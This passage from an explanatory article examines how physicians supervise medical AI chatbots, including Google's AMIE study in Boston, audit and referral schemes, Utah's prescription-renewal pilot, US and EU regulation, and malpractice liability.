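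Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A physician who makes ten low-stakes answers worse but stops one patient with a brain haemorrhage from going to bed has probably done more good than harm. This is the best medical argument for review, but the trials above mostly report average scores, so they don't show how often reviewers catch the rare severe error. The experiments with planted errors are a reason not to assume that they will. When a model is nearly always right, a reviewer gets little practice at finding mistakes and has little reason to expect one.

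Supervision also gives patients someone who is responsible for the decision, which is why Parsons and Rodman value it. But a responsible physician can still miss errors, so a hospital that also wants supervision to catch them needs evidence that its reviewers do so.

A doctor who reviews one patient at a time cannot see some failures. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system (not a chatbot) that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who dismissed one false alarm could not have learned either rate from that case.

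### Succi on rubber-stamping

Succi conceded to Medical Economics that he knew of no way to ensure that review never becomes a formality. The main check he offered was each physician's own tolerance for liability risk.

He compared it to how physicians already sign off on notes by nurse practitioners and residents, which some read more critically than others. The comparison is realistic, but it weakens his case. If the safeguard depends on each doctor's tolerance for risk, two patients with the same chatbot error could get very different protection. A low tolerance for risk also doesn't help a doctor who reads a wrong answer carefully and still finds it convincing.

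Succi suggested requiring AI tools, including those that draft visit notes, to explain their output, which might reduce the physician's mental load. But explanations did not remove the harm in Jabbour's study, and CORA's errors were accepted more often when citations appeared to support them. A physician who is short of time may treat a good explanation as a reason not to check.

Rajpurkar instead proposed that clinicians review fewer cases. In his scheme for radiology, AI would handle the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. That would leave them more time for difficult cases. But the scheme depends on the AI's confidence reliably matching its accuracy. No physician would review the cases in which the AI is wrong with high confidence, the error that worries Succi most.

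Liability may not encourage careful review in the way Succi hopes, either. Sánchez says a clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding a correct one. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that a doctor who might have to defend overruling an AI could see agreeing with it as the safer choice.

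## How supervision is arranged in practice and in law

A clinic that promises physician supervision of its patient chatbot could mean several different arrangements. A physician might watch each conversation live or approve every answer before the patient sees it. Physicians might instead read the transcripts the next morning, check a sample every month, or step in only when the software refers a patient to them. These arrangements stop different errors and take very different amounts of time.

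| Arrangement | What it can stop | Physician time |
|---|---|---|
| Watching live | A dangerous turn in the conversation, before the patient acts on it | The whole conversation, for every patient |
| Approving each output | Bad advice, before the patient receives it | Reading and deciding, for every patient |
| Reviewing afterwards | Harm that takes longer to develop than the review takes to happen | Reading, for every patient |
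| Auditing samples | Repeated errors, mostly for future patients | Reading, for a few patients |
| Taking referrals | Errors in cases the software recognises as difficult | Only the referred cases |

### Watching every conversation

Google tested live supervision of its medical chatbot AMIE at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026, and Schaekermann (2026) announced them for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The researchers included Brodeur and Rodman, who had worked on the *Science* study.

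In the team's preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, patients who had booked an urgent care visit for a single complaint typed to AMIE from a computer at home up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, summarised what it had understood and invited corrections. It then listed possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, next steps to discuss at the visit. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary.

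AMIE had to take the patient's history itself, which the written cases in the Mass General Brigham study did not require. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 21 models in that study, with no medical fine-tuning. Google had added instructions that led the model through the stages of a consultation, and left its reasoning mode on. Halfway through, the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow.

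Seven internists took turns as supervisors. Each watched the patient's screen over a video call, with their camera and microphone off. They had instructions to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if they saw an immediate risk that someone would be hurt, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm. Afterwards the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

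Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those also attended their appointment. The supervisors never stopped a chat on safety grounds. That is encouraging, but 98 conversations are too few to rule out an uncommon danger. Even if 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 98.

The preprint describes three occasions when supervisors spoke up. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The journal version gives higher counts. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reported one hallucination and five conversations in which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's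 AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

A supervisor had something to correct or add for roughly one patient in 16, even though no chat met the criteria for stopping. Advice on when to go to hospital is a small addition, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose condition worsens before the appointment, and a patient using the chatbot alone would not have received it.

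Live monitoring also missed a possible problem. According to Hits Radio, a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. Whether AMIE was wrong to mention cancer depends on how likely it was. A physician might have mentioned it too, or waited for a test result first.

### How well the diagnoses agreed

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and decided on the final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched that diagnosis, exactly or very closely, in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). The diagnosis was among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and in the full list of up to seven in 90%.

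These figures are not fully independent of AMIE, because the treating clinicians had its list before the visit and their chart notes helped determine the final diagnosis. A diagnostic test confirmed that diagnosis in 46 of the 98 cases. Agreement was somewhat lower in those cases, though still high, and they are the better guide.

Eight physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The researchers suggest that AMIE kept a wider range of possible diagnoses because it had less information. The clinicians could examine the patient and open the medical record, and most also had AMIE's transcript.

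The wide lists are hard to reconcile with Rao's account of models that narrow to one answer. They fit better with Succi's other worry, that listing too many conditions leads to needless tests. AMIE's plans stayed in a research file, so nobody in this study had a test because of them.

### What one supervised group can show

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group, and the visits might have gone just as well with a good paper questionnaire. Google's headline about better relationships between patients and physicians is based largely on interviews and surveys. Clinicians said that patients arrived better prepared and that rapport formed faster. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits.

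The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the team excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. They knew a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. None of them needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test the decision to send a patient there, which ChatGPT Health got wrong in Mount Sinai's scenarios.

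Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study. Many of the researchers work for Google, and Rodman was a visiting researcher there for part of the study. Those interests matter more for the ratings, which call for judgement, than for the count of stopped chats, although supervisors from the study's own team decided whether to stop a chat.

Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the chatbot would be without such close oversight. The researchers agree that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, subject to ethics approval. The new study will have controlled comparisons, which the Boston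 study lacked.

Having a physician watch each chat live makes little sense as a routine way to run a clinic. Each patient required one physician for the chat and a clinician for the visit, and supervisors also had to help with logins and screen sharing. The researchers call the arrangement resource-intensive and a possible "gold standard" for safety oversight. It suits the first hundred patients to use a new system, when nobody yet knows what might go wrong.

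### Approving each output

A physician who approves the chatbot's work before the patient receives any advice doesn't have to be present for the conversation. Google has also tried this with AMIE in simulated consultations. AMIE took the history without giving advice, then sent its diagnoses and plan to an overseeing physician after the conversation ended. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE gave that physician better material than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians in the same role.

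According to the preprint, medical chatbots built on LLMs usually operate under a similar arrangement, in which licensed clinicians review the transcripts and patients get a prescription only after a physician's review.

Succi's employer, Mass General Brigham, offers something close to this through Care Connect, a virtual primary care service it opened in September 2025. An AI agent from the company K Health questions the patient and sends a summary, with suggestions, to a physician, who sees the patient by video and makes the decisions. The paper's limit to low-uncertainty tasks would exclude this use, although the study did not test K Health's product.

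Approving an AI's work can save a physician time if the AI questions patients well. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review, describes a randomised trial at two Chinese centres that analysed 2,069 patients. One group spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA, which wrote a report for the specialist with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used it. They also rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

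Live supervision would eliminate that saving of about a minute and a quarter. A physician who also watched the chat would spend more than six and a half minutes on each patient, one and a half times as long as without the chatbot.

The trial's figures concern time and communication, so they can't show whether specialists caught PreA's mistakes. A visit could be shorter because the doctor had fewer routine questions to ask or because the doctor accepted the report too readily. Succi admits he can't prevent rubber-stamping, and the risk is greatest when doctors approve drafts, because a queue encourages them to work quickly.

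### Reviewing afterwards

If a physician reviews the conversation after it has ended, the patient gets an answer immediately and the physician can still call back. How much harm the review prevents depends on how soon it happens. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a blood pressure tablet, the correction can usually wait until the next day, but a patient with the sudden headache from the Oxford trial can't wait that long.

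At the French health insurer Alan, a physician must rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. Researchers testing Therabot, a mental health chatbot, monitored all of its responses and contacted the patient if one was inappropriate or raised an immediate safety concern. Both arrangements require someone to be on duty whenever patients can use the chatbot, so checking replies after they are sent saves less time than it might seem to.

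Reviews also fail for practical reasons. In the Boston study, clinicians were supposed to read AMIE's transcript before the visit, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they had no chance to. Clinicians returned surveys for only 61% of visits, so the true proportion could be higher or lower. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, and staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Some clinicians also complained that the transcript arrived outside their preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once. Connecting the chatbot to the record system would fix much of this, but a hospital that relies on these reviews should measure how often they happen.

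### Auditing samples and taking referrals

An audit can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice one patient at a time. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 alerts and found that clinical officers often failed to follow sound advice. The clinics could then work on how officers responded to alerts as well as on the model.

Audits are poor at finding rare errors. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of containing such a conversation. A clinic would have to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one. It could do better by sampling more heavily from conversations about chest pain or breathlessness, where a mistake would do the most harm.

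The cheapest arrangement is for the software to decide which patients need a human. Hippocratic AI, a US company, designs its agents to hand over to nurses, and according to the preprint it gives them only low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis. That restriction matters because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer with high confidence won't refer the patient to a human.

Researchers extracted the probability AMIE assigned to each diagnosis at every turn of the conversation. AMIE grew more confident as the conversation went on, whether or not it was heading toward the right answer, and greater confidence was not associated with greater accuracy. In this study, a rule that referred patients whenever AMIE was unsure would have missed many of its errors. Referral rules based on the patient, such as referring anyone who mentions chest pain, don't depend on the model's confidence.

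Utah is trying a mix of these arrangements for repeat prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI can renew about 190 common medicines for patients who already take them. The list excludes pain-management drugs, ADHD drugs, and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can renew prescriptions in that class by itself, but it refers doubtful cases to a physician.

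The first 250 reviews should expose common faults. But a system that got one renewal in 100 wrong would have about an 8% chance of passing all 250, even if the physicians noticed every mistake. To detect rarer faults, the state would need continued audits and reports of what happened to patients.

### When the software is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Regulators judge that intention largely by the maker's claims. OpenAI's statement that its health product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is therefore legally useful as well as a warning to patients, though a disclaimer isn't decisive if the product is promoted or designed for those purposes.

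The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

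A program that suggests causes of breathlessness to a physician might be exempt from the device rules. The same program would not be exempt if it gave the list to the patient, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. Adding a clinician can therefore remove a product from the device rules and from any review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law then relies on the clinician to check the advice, but it requires only that the software make checking possible, not that anyone have time to do it.

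In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of when software for clinicians counts as a device. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. Under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Software used for urgent decisions is still less likely to be exempt, because a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis for the advice.

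That change fits a final diagnosis better than a differential, which by definition has several appropriate answers. It also makes it more important that the clinician can review the reasoning, which can be difficult with an LLM. In the Boston study, the researchers did not show clinicians AMIE's step-by-step reasoning, largely because it was too long to read before a visit.

The FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine mostly to the states, so a family doctor who types a case into ChatGPT breaks no device rule, even if the case is uncertain.

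### State laws

Several states have passed laws on what AI may do or how it may be presented. Since January 2026, California has barred developers and operators from using titles or phrases that imply that an AI's health advice comes from a licensed person. Nevada has a similar ban for mental health care. These laws address deception, so a chatbot that is presented as software doesn't breach them by giving a wrong diagnosis.

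Illinois went further in August 2025 with a therapy law that bars AI from conducting therapy with clients or making treatment decisions by itself. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan the AI generates. Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients that they are using it. Both laws require review, which the federal exemption doesn't, but neither can guarantee that the review is careful.

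Another California law, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that clinics write with generative AI. Each message must carry a notice that AI produced it and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. If that review was hasty, it gives the patient little protection, and without the notice the patient has less reason to be careful.

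Utah could run its prescription pilot because it has a programme that lets companies test AI under agreed exceptions to state rules. Prescribing laws elsewhere are generally written for licensed humans, which the Cicero Institute's model bill would change.

### The European rule

The European Union regulates medical software as a device, and its AI Act of 2024 adds duties. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions normally needs an independent assessment before sale. The AI Act classes AI systems that need this assessment as high-risk, and Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

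Under the article, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. A hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a physician to approve every output, so a hospital could choose any of the five arrangements if it suited the risk.

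These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. The device rules already apply, but like the American ones they depend on the maker's stated purpose, so a general chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis may fall outside both sets of rules.

### Who is liable

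When a physician in the United States signs off on a chatbot's advice, malpractice law treats the decision as the physician's. A court asks whether the physician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have in the same circumstances. The software's recommendation is one of those circumstances, but it isn't a defence in itself. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of physicians it employs, and a patient might also argue that the hospital chose or monitored the software badly.

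The patient can try to sue the developer as well. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" under strict liability rules for defective goods. A developer can also argue that it supplied a tool to a trained professional who was responsible for using it properly. A physician's signature therefore tends to shift liability from the developer to the physician, who may have had only a minute to read the model's output.

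Liability is less clear under lighter forms of supervision. A physician who audits 50 transcripts a month has not approved the advice in the others. If a patient from one of the unaudited conversations were harmed, the more natural target for a claim would be the clinic that decided a monthly sample was enough. In the Boston study, a supervisor debriefed the patient and a different clinician treated them, so both could have been involved in an overlooked error.

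When no physician signs off, there may be no clinician whose conduct a court can judge. The injured person then has to sue the company for negligence, a defective product or misleading claims, as in the two lawsuits against OpenAI over the blood clot and the epilepsy medication. The company can point to its disclaimers and the user's own decisions in its defense. In Utah, Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI, so an injured patient at least has someone to claim against.

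European patients will soon have a clearer route to compensation from the makers of AI software. EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. National law will continue to govern claims against doctors.

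### Compared with the researchers' recommendation

Rao and colleagues recommend "targeted, clinician-supervised use in low-uncertainty tasks". Hippocratic AI's agents come closest to meeting these three conditions, because they handle a narrow set of low-risk tasks and nurses are ready to take over.

The Boston study met two of the demands. AMIE had one job, and physicians supervised it more closely than any working clinic could manage. But the job included suggesting diagnoses to people with new symptoms before any examination or test, the stage at which Rao's team considers models least reliable. If the paper's limit is right, this use would not be responsible outside research, even with a physician watching every word. The supervisors never stopped AMIE for safety reasons, which is weak evidence against so strict a limit, but they did make additions, which supports keeping the physician.

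Utah's pilot covers prescription renewals, a targeted task that usually involves little uncertainty. A physician reviews each of the first 250 renewals in a drug class, but not every one after that. Succi counts renewals as high-risk.

The American exemption depends on who receives the advice and whether they can check it, and European device rules depend mainly on how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. None of these laws uses uncertainty as its test. A regulator who wanted to adopt the paper's limit would have to define a low-uncertainty task, because Rao and colleagues don't.

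A clinic would also have to recognise such a task before the conversation starts. In the Boston study, staff screened patients by the complaint recorded when they booked. Two of the 114 who began a chat wanted to discuss something else, one a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem. The researchers had ruled out both subjects as unsuitable for AMIE, but the problems emerged only after the patients had started talking to it.
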